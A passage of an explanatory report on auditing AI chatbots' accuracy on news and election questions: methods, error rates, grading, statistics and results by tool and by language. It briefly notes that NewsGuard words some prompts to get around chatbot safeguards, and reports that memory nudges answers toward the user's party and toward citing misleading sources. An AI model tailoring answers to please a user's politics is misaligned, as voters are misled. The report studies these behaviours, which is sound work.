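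The Stanford researchers also found that in 39% of the errors, the chatbot had not found a sufficiently relevant page, and in another 33% it had answered from a different page on the same topic. When a chatbot found the right page, it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, partly because the chatbots often relied on English pages instead of the Hindi report. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot answered 10% after finding an industry website that gave 10–12%. The researchers graded this as wrong because it differed from the BBC article. The chatbot had failed to find the right source, but its answer was not necessarily false.

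### Tests built on false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat falsehoods already in circulation. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), its testers word each prompt in three ways. One is neutral, one assumes the false claim is true, and one tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they did not answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which it says led chatbots to stop declining prompts and to draw on unreliable pages, including some planted by Russian propaganda networks.

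The trend reverses if refusals count as failures, as they do in NewsGuard's "fail rate". By that measure, failures fell from 49% to 35%, and the share of answers that corrected the false claim rose from 51% to 65%. Which measure is better depends on the harm being studied, because a refusal doesn't mislead anyone but leaves a false rumour uncorrected.

The figures also change sharply from month to month. The rate of repeated falsehoods was 28% in June 2025, which NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* linked to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. It fell to 20% in July, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), then rose to 35% in August. That 15-point rise was almost as large as the rise over the whole year.

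Results for single chatbots are based on even fewer answers. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) used ten false claims, and three wordings of each would give 30 answers per chatbot. If the 2025 tests were the same size, Gemini's reported increase from 7% to 17% meant going from two answers to five.

In January 2026, the average for 11 chatbots was just over 28%. NewsGuard ran another round in May but gave no overall rate in its public summary. The companies did not immediately reply when Euronews (2025) asked them about the August 2025 results. Mistral's chatbot had repeated false claims in 37% of answers in both years. Responding earlier to a different test by the newspaper *Les Echos*, Mistral said the problems there involved its assistants both with and without web search.

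### Why the rates differ so much

The rates in these studies run from 9% to more than 60%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

| Test | Task | What counts as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, early 2026 | Short factual questions | Main answer wrong | 9% of summaries |
| Oumi, early 2026 | Same questions | Cited passage does not support the claim | 33% of claims |
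| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Multiple choice on the day's news | Wrong option | 12% of answers |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Prompts about known falsehoods | Repeats the falsehood | More than 28% of answers |
| EBU, mid-2025 | Common news questions | Any significant problem | 45% of answers |
| CJR, February 2025 | Finding the article behind an excerpt | Wrong article, publisher or link | More than 60% of answers |

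Oumi's two rates show this most clearly, because they describe the same summaries. Only 39% of those summaries were both correct and fully supported, which gives a third failure rate of 61%. Even the 9% error rate may understate the share of summaries containing false claims, because Oumi checked only whether each summary got the requested fact right, not whether everything else in it was true.

Some tests also deliberately use questions that are likely to produce errors. NewsGuard asks only about subjects on which a falsehood is already spreading, so its 28% error rate does not apply to news questions in general. Voters may ask about such rumours in the last week of a campaign, however. The EBU took its questions from common searches and included many easy ones.

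Comparisons over time are just as risky. Grok 3 failed 94% of the Tow Center's requests in February 2025, and a year later Grok 4 got 95% of Stanford's questions right. The newer model may well be better, but the two figures can't show by how much, because one test involved finding a web address and the other choosing among five options. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) erred in concluding from different tests with different questions that the Tow results "have not improved".

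Multiplying a test's error rate by the number of users is also unreliable. Several news reports applied the 9% rate for AI Overviews to all Google searches and estimated millions of wrong answers an hour. That assumes people's searches are as hard as SimpleQA's deliberately challenging questions, and that Google shows a summary every time. When the EBU considered including AI Overviews in its 2025 study, it found that Google often showed none for current news, including for most of the study's 30 questions.

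## How an audit of voters' questions is carried out

General tests seldom cover the rules a voter needs, such as her county's deadline for correcting a ballot signature. To measure errors here, researchers carry out a voter-question audit. They choose voters' questions, write down the correct answers from official information, put the questions to AI tools, grade the replies against those answers and calculate rates. A choice at any of these steps can change the result.

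### The Bing Chat study of 2023

Later audits largely follow the pattern of a study of Bing Chat that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics carried out before the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election two weeks later. Political scientists, communication researchers and journalists helped draft questions that voters might type, and native speakers translated them from English. The questions covered voting procedure, polls, candidates, party positions and the scandal over Hubert Aiwanger.

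The team wrote 3,515 questions but could use only 867, because Bing's checks against automated access kept interrupting the collection. The team repeated many of these between 21 August and 2 October and gathered 5,759 conversations, each with one question and one answer. Every conversation started in a fresh browser with a German or Swiss internet connection and matching language and region settings. The researchers simulated no user history and left the chatbot in its default "Balanced" style. Microsoft later recommended the stricter "Precise" style for sensitive topics, but most users probably never changed the setting.

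Thirteen graders then sorted 1,374 of the conversations into categories using a set of written rules, called a coding scheme. An answer with any misleading or nonsensical claim counted as a factual error. An answer without one counted as an evasion if the chatbot refused, answered a different question, challenged the question's framing or added a caveat that the information might be incomplete or change. Only the remaining answers counted as "absolutely accurate". Correct answers with such a caveat were therefore evasions, so the accurate share is lower than many readers would expect. Graders could also mark any answer as politically imbalanced, and did so for 7%.

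The published text gives the share of answers with errors as 31% in one place and 30% in another. The correct figure is 31%. The sentence that gives 30% swapped the share of answers with errors and the share of accurate answers. In the chart, 420 answers (31%) had errors, 416 (30%) were accurate and 538 (39%) were evasive, and the counts for each language add up to the same totals.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With errors | Errors among non-evasive answers |
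|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 50% |

When the chatbot gave a straight answer, it was wrong about equally often in French and German. It did much better in English. French has a lower figure than German in the column for all errors only because the chatbot evaded more French questions. The researchers asked French questions only about Switzerland, where 51% of answers in all languages were evasive, compared with 16% in Hesse. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the country.

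The researchers asked Bing Chat thirteen times, in German, which candidates were running in Hesse. On 21 August, it named outdated candidates for two parties. On 24 August it named the right ones, but a week later it gave different outdated names. It was right about one time in five, even though the correct information had been online from the start. A researcher who had asked only on 24 August would have found no errors. Answers to the questions the team asked daily did not improve as the elections approached.

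Shortly before the elections, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six questions that had produced bad answers, and the company said it had corrected some of the answers. About a month later, the researchers asked the six questions again by hand, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. If answers had improved only for the original six, Microsoft would have corrected those examples without fixing the tool.

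In the retest, two answers about Bavarian polls now had the right figures, and the chatbot described the Aiwanger scandal correctly. It no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels, apparently because it now refused such questions. But it still put Swiss candidates in the wrong cantons, and it invented a story in response to two of three questions about corruption allegations. It also repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about its earlier errors, so the first test had changed the web pages the chatbot drew on in the second. The retest was too small to give an error rate.

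### Choosing the questions and writing the answer key

Some audits use questions that voters have asked. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the US broadcaster NPR, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven AI tools this way for a nonprofit. Real questions have the vague wording and missing details that a tool must handle, but invented questions let researchers test a rule that often causes voters problems, even if few people ask about it.

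For their 2026 study of ten US states, de la Fuente and colleagues wrote their own questions after consulting current and former election officials. Each state had 15 ordinary questions, seven of which were the same in every state, and five leading questions, which contained a false or misleading claim. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the study's error rates apply to places where mistakes are likely, not to the whole country.

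An overall rate usually gives every question equal weight, although far more voters may ask about opening hours than about provisional ballots. Only the companies know how often people ask each question. *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (2026), a National Democratic Institute guide for election observers, suggests asking the companies for these figures. It also advises observers to keep the wording and order of questions the same for every tool and language. This makes answers comparable, but the result reflects only one phrasing, and the questions about Utah's mail ballots showed how much phrasing can matter.

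In a 2024 audit, Democracy Reporting International asked questions in simple language that was sometimes ambiguous. Some questions had a false premise; for example, they asked how to vote by post in a country that doesn't allow it. These questions test whether a tool corrects a voter's misunderstanding, but auditors should keep the results separate from those for ordinary questions.

The researchers also need an answer key, a set of complete, checked answers to grade against. Before grading began, De la Fuente and colleagues compiled theirs from the websites of state and local election authorities, and consulted news reports about lawsuits and new laws. For each question, the key listed the basic answer and any deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes a voter would need to know.

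The more an answer key requires, the more answers are graded as incomplete. In that study, more than half of the English answers that fell short were correct but incomplete. Counting only outdated and inaccurate answers as failures lowers the failure rate from 29% to 12%.

The answer key also has to match the date of the test. A tool cannot name a voter's polling station before the authorities have published the list, and an answer that was right in June may be wrong after a court ruling in September. Questions about political issues often have no single correct answer, so researchers grade the answers for bias instead. In Sri Lanka in 2025, according to NDI, Democracy Reporting International scored answers about procedure from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a correct answer, and scored answers to political questions on a separate scale from 0 to 2.

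### Collecting the answers

Researchers can type questions into the app that voters use or send them through a developer interface (API), which lets a program query the model directly. An API makes it practical to collect thousands of answers, but the app may add standing instructions, filters and election safeguards that the API lacks. De la Fuente and colleagues used an API for five of their six models and entered the questions by hand for Meta's chatbot, which had no comparable interface.

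Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same benchmark questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times each through the API and five times each through the chat apps. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and repeated answers were 2.1 points more consistent in being right or wrong. Adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' standing instructions to the API requests did not reliably close the gap. The researchers switched off web search where they could, so the gap may differ for election questions, which the tools often answer by searching the web.

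The API and the app can also show different sources. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, Gemini displayed 661 different web domains through the API and 376 through the app. Auditors can't apply a standard correction because the direction of the gap varies. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in the app, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better.

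An audit of the app is closer to what voters see, but companies often make it difficult. Barriers to data access greatly restricted the work on chatbots other than Copilot in AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, a later study of German state elections.

Location matters because election rules vary by place. Researchers can name the place in the question, route their internet connection through it or change the tool's region setting. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) indicated the country to chatbots only through the language of the question. Language alone doesn't show whether a German speaker votes in Austria or Germany. Comparing languages is a separate task and requires translations that preserve the legal meaning. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) makes this comparison for three chatbots in ten languages.

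Most audits use a clean account, although many real users have accounts that store details from earlier conversations. Researchers at Princeton tested the effect of this memory just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people in five states installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts. The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

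The researchers subtracted the ordinary variation between ChatGPT's answers:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

The gap here is the difference in partisan slant, which two AI graders rated on a seven-point scale from favouring Democrats to favouring Republicans. In these preliminary results, memory added about 0.1 points to the gap, and answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. An audit using clean accounts would have missed this small effect. The project didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show whether memory makes false answers more common.

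Audits also rarely include follow-up questions. De la Fuente and colleagues asked every question in a new conversation, and they acknowledge that a voter who believes a rumour may argue with the chatbot until it changes its answer. Testing this requires scripted follow-ups, which may not make sense after an unexpected reply.

Researchers should question the tools at nearly the same time, because a company may update its model between tests. NDI also recommends recording the date, the version and the exact answer, which lets others check the grading.

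### Grading and checks between graders

A grader has to decide whether an answer is wrong, outdated or incomplete, and reasonable graders may disagree. In the Bing Chat study, a second grader looked at an answer only when the first was unsure. This helped with difficult cases, but the study could not measure how often two confident graders would have disagreed.

To find out, researchers can have two people grade the same answers independently. Simple agreement can be misleading, because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Suppose each marks 30% of answers as false and they agree on 85% of them. If they had graded at random with the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

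(0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

De la Fuente and colleagues used a language model to compare each answer to an ordinary question with the answer key and flag possible problems, and seven analysts then assigned the grades. Analysts later regraded a sample of 300 answers independently and reviewed another 300 where the English and Spanish grades differed most. This second check was good for finding grading mistakes that exaggerated the language gap, but it would tend to miss mistakes that concealed one.

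A language model graded the answers to the leading questions. Analysts checked 5% of its grades and judged them 92% to 100% accurate. The study had 600 such answers, so the analysts checked only about 30. Even if all 30 grades had been correct, the model's true error rate could plausibly have been as high as 10%.

Running the same AI grader repeatedly adds little information because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model on one benchmark carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings. The Princeton researchers used graders from both Anthropic and OpenAI, without labelling which answers had used memory. Different models can still share a bias, so human checks remain necessary.

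### Calculating the rate and its margin of error

Bing Chat's error rate was 31% of 1,374 answers. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,374) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points in either direction. This assumes that every answer is independent of the others. Repeated answers to one question are not, because a tool that gets a confusing rule wrong once will often get it wrong again.

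*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a standard correction, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It multiplies the variance by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. A ρ of 0 means two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, while a ρ of 1 means answers to the same question always get the same grade.

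Suppose the researchers had run each question ten times, and answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3. Both values are assumed, not measured in the study. The design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the margin of error would be multiplied by the square root of 3.7, raising it to about 4.7 points. The true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 36%, and the 1,374 answers would give about as much precision as 371 independent ones.

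A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for AI search tools. *Who Gets Named* (2026) measured 0.258 in a study with 20 answers to each of 120 questions, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The correlation can be much higher for other tasks. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found values between 0.59 and 0.95 in tests of computer code. At 0.9, the margin in the Bing example would exceed 7 points. The real Bing sample was also spread less evenly across questions than the example, since one question about Swiss candidates supplied 89 answers across several languages.

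Repeating the same questions soon adds little precision to the overall error rate. With 137 questions and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same question, unlimited repetition would be worth no more than about 460 independent answers. For a fixed number of answers, asking more questions usually gives a more precise overall rate. Researchers still need repeated runs to learn whether a voter would get the same answer tomorrow. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once per model and language, so they could not measure this, and they call the differences between models indicative.

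An audit can measure the difference between tools more precisely than the overall rate if every tool answers the same questions, because a difficult question lowers all their scores and its effect largely cancels out when they are compared. Researchers should therefore compare the tools question by question instead of checking whether their separate margins of error overlap.

The usual formula also fails with very small samples, a problem that *Position* (2025) examines in tests of language models. In another part of the Bing study, the chatbot correctly named the parties' top candidates in Hesse in three of 13 attempts (23%). The usual formula gives a range of 0% to 46%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 8% to 50%, but it still assumes that the 13 answers are independent.

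These margins of error don't account for poorly chosen questions or mistakes in the answer key. A larger sample would narrow the margins without correcting either problem.

### Continuous audits and audits of agents

An audit goes out of date when a company changes its model or filters. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) therefore calls for regular testing with a permanent record of the answers. The record is needed because nobody can test after an election what a chatbot would have told voters the week before.

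The AI Watchman project queries models about hundreds of social and political topics every week. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused to answer questions about abortion more often than usual, then returned to its usual rate a week later. The timing doesn't prove that the debate caused the change, but a one-off audit would probably have missed the rise or recorded it as the model's normal behaviour.

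In an earlier study, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. They added phrases such as "I am a Republican" to some questions to see whether the answers changed, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

Several projects tracked the 2026 midterms. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* presents daily results for four chatbots and had collected 274,931 answers by 1 November. Its published example is a prompt to choose from a list of candidates, which some chatbots answered with only a letter. Such answers are easy to count, but few voters would ask for advice in this form. The LLM Election Observatory also collected answers to election questions over time. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites it as an audit that doesn't reflect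 how people use chatbots, and criticises such audits because they typically rely on APIs and ignore personalisation.

Personalisation is harder to audit when the tool works as an agent, meaning that the model decides when to search and which pages to open. If two users get different answers, the cause could be the tool's memory, the search results or chance. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) proposes a framework, TRACE, that runs a model inside open-source software, where researchers can change one component at a time and record every step.

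Hagar took five questions about the midterms from the LLM Election Observatory and gave six models the same ten search results for each. Most of the results came from articles that chatbots had cited in the Observatory's records, and one result per question contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar varied only a short memory about the user, such as a party identity or a favourite news publisher. One memory mentioned a houseplant, to check whether having any memory at all made a difference. Hagar ran every combination ten times, with and without memory, for 3,000 trials in total.

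A stated preference for a publisher made the models 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite it among their first three sources. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted those sources to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. Mentioning a houseplant had no detectable effect.

When models had a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, they cited the misleading articles 6.3 percentage points more often on average. The increase varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the articles in 54% of its answers with this memory and 24% without any memory, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. A model can cite an article to rebut it, so these figures do not measure how often it endorsed the false claim.

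TRACE lets researchers identify the cause of a change because they control everything the model receives. However, it does not reproduce a commercial chatbot, whose memory may be longer, less explicit or stored in another way. The Princeton audit, by contrast, recorded answers from people's real accounts, but the researchers could not choose what ChatGPT had stored about each person.

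## What audits of voters' questions found, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, more than 40 US election officials and AI experts put 26 voter questions to five language models. The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the newsroom Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study, ran the test through developer interfaces. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) reported that the experts rated 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 39% incomplete.

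All five models gave wrong instructions for registering to vote in Nevada. Four did not account for same-day registration, which the state had introduced in 2019, so a voter who asked shortly before the election might have given up on registering. When the experts asked where to vote in 19121, a zip code in a mostly Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no voting precinct had that code, an answer every rater called harmful.

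The 51% counts only answers that more than half of the raters judged inaccurate. Among all answers, 63% drew an objection from at least one expert. The questions were in English only, according to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, so the test can't compare answers in English and Spanish. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about one answer in five inaccurate, while Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral each got more than 60% wrong.

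### Voting rules and deadlines

Audits of newer tools have found far fewer errors on basic voting questions. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the US nonprofit States United tested the free version of ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 answers in six states to three questions: how to register, when the primary is and when the general election is. They found factual errors in 6.9% of Google's answers (about 15) and 8.2% of ChatGPT's (about 23). In January and February 2026, they asked a longer list of questions in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania and found no errors in 402 responses.

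That zero is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Google stopped writing summaries for many election questions partway through the test, so at least 79 of the responses contained only links and had little chance of stating a wrong deadline. The researchers also used only about 30 different questions, counting each state's version separately. If the answers to each question were either all right or all wrong, finding no errors on 30 questions would still be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10% on similar ones. The tools probably did improve, since the second round repeated the three original questions, but it left out three of the six original states.

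For the much more detailed ISD study of ten states, published in September 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues collected 2,400 answers from six models. Of these, 1,800 were answers to ordinary voters' questions, half in English and half in Spanish. Analysts graded 71% of the 900 English answers to these questions as accurate and complete, 16% as correct but incomplete, 6% as outdated and 6% as inaccurate in some other way.

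Some errors concerned basic facts. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. Some answers wrongly suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, although some states restrict this and violations can carry criminal penalties. The incomplete answers varied more in seriousness. Some left out a useful detail, while others failed to tell a voter without identification that she could cast a provisional ballot.

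Error rates also varied by state, with 7% of answers outdated or inaccurate in Georgia and 28% in Ohio. The share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 30% for the weakest model to 83% for the strongest in Ohio, and from 27% to 87% in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in the models' abilities. If they are right, a better model would help in Ohio. In Arizona, where every model scored 70% or less, improving the answers may also require official pages that are easier to find.

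In October 2026, Dewey Square Group tested seven tools with real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) and found a similar error rate. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors serious enough to mislead someone, who might then turn up on the wrong day or leave out a required step.

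The 12% in the ISD study and the 13.9% in the IFPG study are the easiest of the recent rates to compare, because both count outdated and inaccurate answers about how to vote. Together they suggest that in 2026 a US voter who asked in English how to vote got a false answer about one time in eight. The match may be partly luck, since ISD deliberately chose states where mistakes were likely. In the ISD study, De la Fuente and colleagues judged that all of the false answers could mislead a voter, while IFPG judged that fewer than half of the false answers in its study could.

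### Who is on the ballot

The tools did worse on questions about candidates than on questions about procedure. In States United's second round, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and Google's summaries did so in 44.4%. These percentages come from few answers, probably 16 of 18 for ChatGPT and 4 of 9 for Google. Every answer about Arizona's race was incomplete. At least nine people had declared their candidacy there, and others could still file.

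Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that a tool might name the Republican and the Democrat but omit third-party candidates, leading the voter to think only two people are running. The researchers graded such answers incomplete rather than inaccurate because the people named were real candidates. This is one reason the study could report no errors.

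States United blames the gaps on candidate lists that change faster than the tools retrieve new information. But the tools still made mistakes in October, when the lists had settled. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), in *The Washington Post*, analysed more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every US county. Each guide was supposed to list all the races and candidates on the ballot at that address.

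Every US voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48% of the guides did not give the congressional district for the address. Of those that did, 22% gave the wrong one and so directed voters to candidates they could not vote for. These were about 11% of all the guides (0.52 × 0.22). In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) presented the 48% as an error rate, although those guides gave no district.

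Some guides contained mistakes that a voter might not notice. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none that year. Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and then said Steny Hoyer faced a Republican challenger there, although he had announced his retirement in January. Claude named two candidates for Wyoming's Senate race, but one was running for state treasurer and the other for superintendent of public instruction.

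The journalists traced several errors to voter-guide websites that also appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing myvotega.com, a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The error was unintentional, and the site's owner, Kevin Cronin, who was surprised that ChatGPT had used it, corrected the page.

The *Post*'s test gave a county of a few hundred people as much weight as Los Angeles County, so its results do not translate directly into a share of voters. This weighting may also make the task look easier than it is for most voters, because a sparsely populated county usually lies in a single district, while a large city is divided among several. The total of just over 3,000 guides, in a country with about 3,100 counties, suggests that most addresses went to only one of the six chatbots, so differences between chatbots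 may partly reflect the addresses they received.

### Questions about the wider campaign

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, reported much higher error rates in May 2026. According to its *Introducing NewsBench*, it put 3,136 prompts about news and public affairs to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. About 30% contained at least one factual error. For elections, the share was nearly 36%, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

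Forum AI's midterm questions went far beyond voting procedure to other "voting-relevant" topics, including public opinion, the economy, AI and Iran. About a third of answers on these topics contained an error. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives separate error rates of 27% for the economy, prices and tariffs, and 45% for Iran and war powers. In one typical error, Claude attributed two quotations about Democrats' social media presence to Raul Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. Such an answer could mislead voters, but would not send them to the wrong polling place.

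Forum AI also announced that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed. This figure includes partisan slant and citations of foreign state-controlled media as well as factual errors, so a factually accurate answer could be counted as flawed for linking to one such source.

AI judges graded the answers. Forum AI adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If the judges were wrong in the other 14% of cases, always in the same direction, a reported error rate of 36% could mean a true rate of 22% or 50%. Mistakes in both directions would partly cancel out, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show by how much.

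For *Electoral Hallucinations*, the British think tank Demos also asked about more than procedure. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika before Scotland's parliamentary election of May 2026. Each service was asked 75 questions about three real constituencies, all on 27 March, according to Robinson in *A Scottish Post*. Local Government Lawyer reported that 34.1% of the responses contained factual errors. The services got the election date wrong, gave false information about voter ID, and invented a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal.

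The voter ID mistake could have come from applying general British guidance to the wrong election, since people need photo ID to vote in person at a UK general election but not at a Scottish Parliament election. The invented scandals are harder to explain this way, and resemble the ones Bing Chat produced in 2023.

The Scottish average is hard to interpret because it includes Replika, which people mainly use for companionship. A voter looking for a polling station would be more likely to try Google. The study also tested the chatbots on only one day, so it cannot show how stable their answers were. BBC Wales tested six chatbots with fictional voter profiles days before the Welsh election in the same month. A passage quoted in *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* describes the Welsh results as close to Scotland's but gives no error rate.

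### Differences between tools

An average across several tools can hide large differences. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 150 ordinary answers from each model in each language, and the table shows the share they graded accurate and complete. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are calculated from the reported declines.

| Model | Company | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 89% | 82% |
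| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 66% | About 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 64% | About 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 61% | 38% |

With 150 answers, a score near 64% has a margin of error of about eight points, even if the answers are independent. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were clearly ahead in English, but the order of the other four could easily change in another test. The researchers caution against comparing Muse Spark directly with the rest, because they had to question it by hand.

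GPT-5.5 and Gemini both scored far above the other models. GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sites. Gemini gave 2,648, 38% of them to government sites, and cited more civic groups and commercial pages. The number and type of sources therefore did not explain which models did well.

De la Fuente and colleagues found that, among the five models they reached through an API, more expensive answers were more often complete. An average answer cost 17.5 cents from GPT-5.5 and 1.7 cents from DeepSeek. The researchers conclude that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. Their data only weakly support this, because they compared models from five companies, all in the versions offered free to consumers. A proper test would compare the free and paid versions of the same chatbot.

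Other US audits also found large gaps between tools. Bot Mutiny reports that in the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every tool answered the same number of questions, the other four gave such answers about 7% of the time on average. Claude users therefore faced a higher risk than the overall rate of 13.9% suggests, while users of most other tools faced a lower one.

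Across all the topics in Forum AI's test, 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had this error rate despite having the best average score for source quality. Forum AI counted an answer as wrong if it contained even one error, which tends to penalize tools that write longer answers. In the 2024 test, Angwin and colleagues found inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones.

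ChatGPT did better than Claude in all three of these US audits, but its Scottish results are a reason not to treat it as generally reliable. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* reports errors in 46.2% of ChatGPT's answers there and 8.97% of Grok's. These percentages are consistent with 36 and 7 answers out of 78, though Robinson reports 75 questions. If the answers were independent, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The tools may have searched differently that day, or Grok may have avoided more questions, but the published rates alone are not enough to tell.

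In the *Post*'s test, ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named none. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ gave a wrong district for more than one address in five. A voter who gets no district has to look it up, but she is less likely to study the wrong candidates.

### Spanish and other languages

Every model in the ISD study did worse in Spanish. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%, while the share of outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% to 18%. Nearly two thirds of the decline came from answers that were correct but incomplete.

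When the researchers asked in English whether they could vote by mail in a particular state, 77% of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% in Spanish. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer only for Arizona, and DeepSeek only for Colorado and Michigan. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so shorter answers don't explain the gap.

The gap also appeared in states where the English answers were good. Pennsylvania had the best English results, but its share of accurate and complete answers fell from 82% in English to 57% in Spanish. Minnesota's fell from 77% to 50%, the largest drop of any state. The researchers found no strong link between the gap and the share of a state's population that speaks Spanish. They argue that companies should test completeness separately in each language, because a model that improves in English may still leave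 out the same exceptions in Spanish.

Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, the Reuters Institute found that answers were inconsistent across languages. Following some of them would have invalidated a person's vote, according to the institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* (2024). Its later study of the UK election, *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, found that two chatbots linked mainly to news sites and considerably less often to official sources. In the ISD study, government pages made up 60% of citations for ordinary questions. The UK study also asked about claims that fact-checkers had examined, which probably explains part of the difference.

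Recent audits outside the United States and Britain seldom give an error rate comparable to these, so voters in countries such as Germany and India have much less current evidence to go on than American voters. AlgorithmWatch studied chatbots before the 2024 German state elections and says its work substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. For *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts in 15 countries scored eight free chatbots in 2025 on factuality, neutrality, balance and tone. They assessed short texts on civic subjects, not voting rules, so a good score does not show that a chatbot would give the right registration deadline.

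### Why the rates range from zero to more than a third

The table brings together the main error rates. It leaves out correct but incomplete answers, which would raise several of them.

| Audit and test date | Questions | Tools | What counts as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues, January 2024 | 26 voters' questions | Five models, by API | Most raters call the answer inaccurate | 51% |
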